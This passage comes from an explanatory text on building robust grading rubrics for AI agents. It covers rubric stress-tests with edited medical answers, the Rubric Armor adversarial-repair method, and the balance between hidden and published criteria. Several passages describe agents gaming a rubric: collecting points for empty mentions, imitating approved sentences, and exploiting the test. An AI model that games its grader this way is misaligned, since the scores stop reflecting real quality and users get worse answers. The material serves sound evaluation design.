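Stored answers are also useful for testing a rubric against known faults. The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how much each edit changed the score. This table compares the usual weighted sum with their own rewritten rubric, which groups the criteria and states what makes an answer fail each group:

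| Edit | Weighted sum (points) | Rewritten rubric (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording should not affect the score, so changes of about one point mean little. The rewritten rubric gives fewer points for empty mentions and penalises the needless test. But an answer that omits the most important advice still loses only 2.2 points, which a model could easily regain. The designer can discover this before running or training any agent.

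*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such faults. One model writes a deliberately poor answer that still meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the poor answer now scores lower and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

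On nine sets of answer pairs, the resulting rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The figure was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out poor answers. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

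Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken verdict from the second model can end up in the rubric. To guard against this, a designer can use each revised rubric to rescore stored answers that experts consider good, and reject any revision that lowers those scores without a reason the experts accept.

Rescoring existing answers shows how strict a new rubric is for them. Once trainers have seen the new criteria, their agents will write different answers, which the designer also has to collect and check.

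### How much to tell developers

The less developers know about the criteria, the harder it is for them to tune an agent to the rubric. But they also have less notice of what the designer expects. If a shop secretly deducts points for messages over 100 words, a developer whose agent explains refunds thoroughly will lose points, and the score will measure how well the developer guessed the shop's preferences.

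The designer can publish the expectations and hold back the exact checks. The lamp shop's public rules could say that messages must be accurate, relevant and no longer than the customer needs. A hidden criterion could check whether a message promises payment sooner than the shop can make it. The public accuracy rule gives an honest developer fair notice of this, but a trainer who can't see the check can't simply teach the agent one approved sentence about payment times. If a hidden criterion doesn't follow from any published expectation, the designer should publish an expectation that covers it or drop the criterion.

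People can still disagree about what counts as relevant or too long when expectations are broad. Publishing a few graded examples for each expectation helps, although trainers will imitate them. When publishing an old final set, the designer can include the hidden criteria and the judge's verdicts so that developers can challenge mistakes. For an agent that gives medical advice, I would accept a more predictable test in order to tell developers more clearly what is expected, and spend more on having experts read responses to catch agents that exploit the test.
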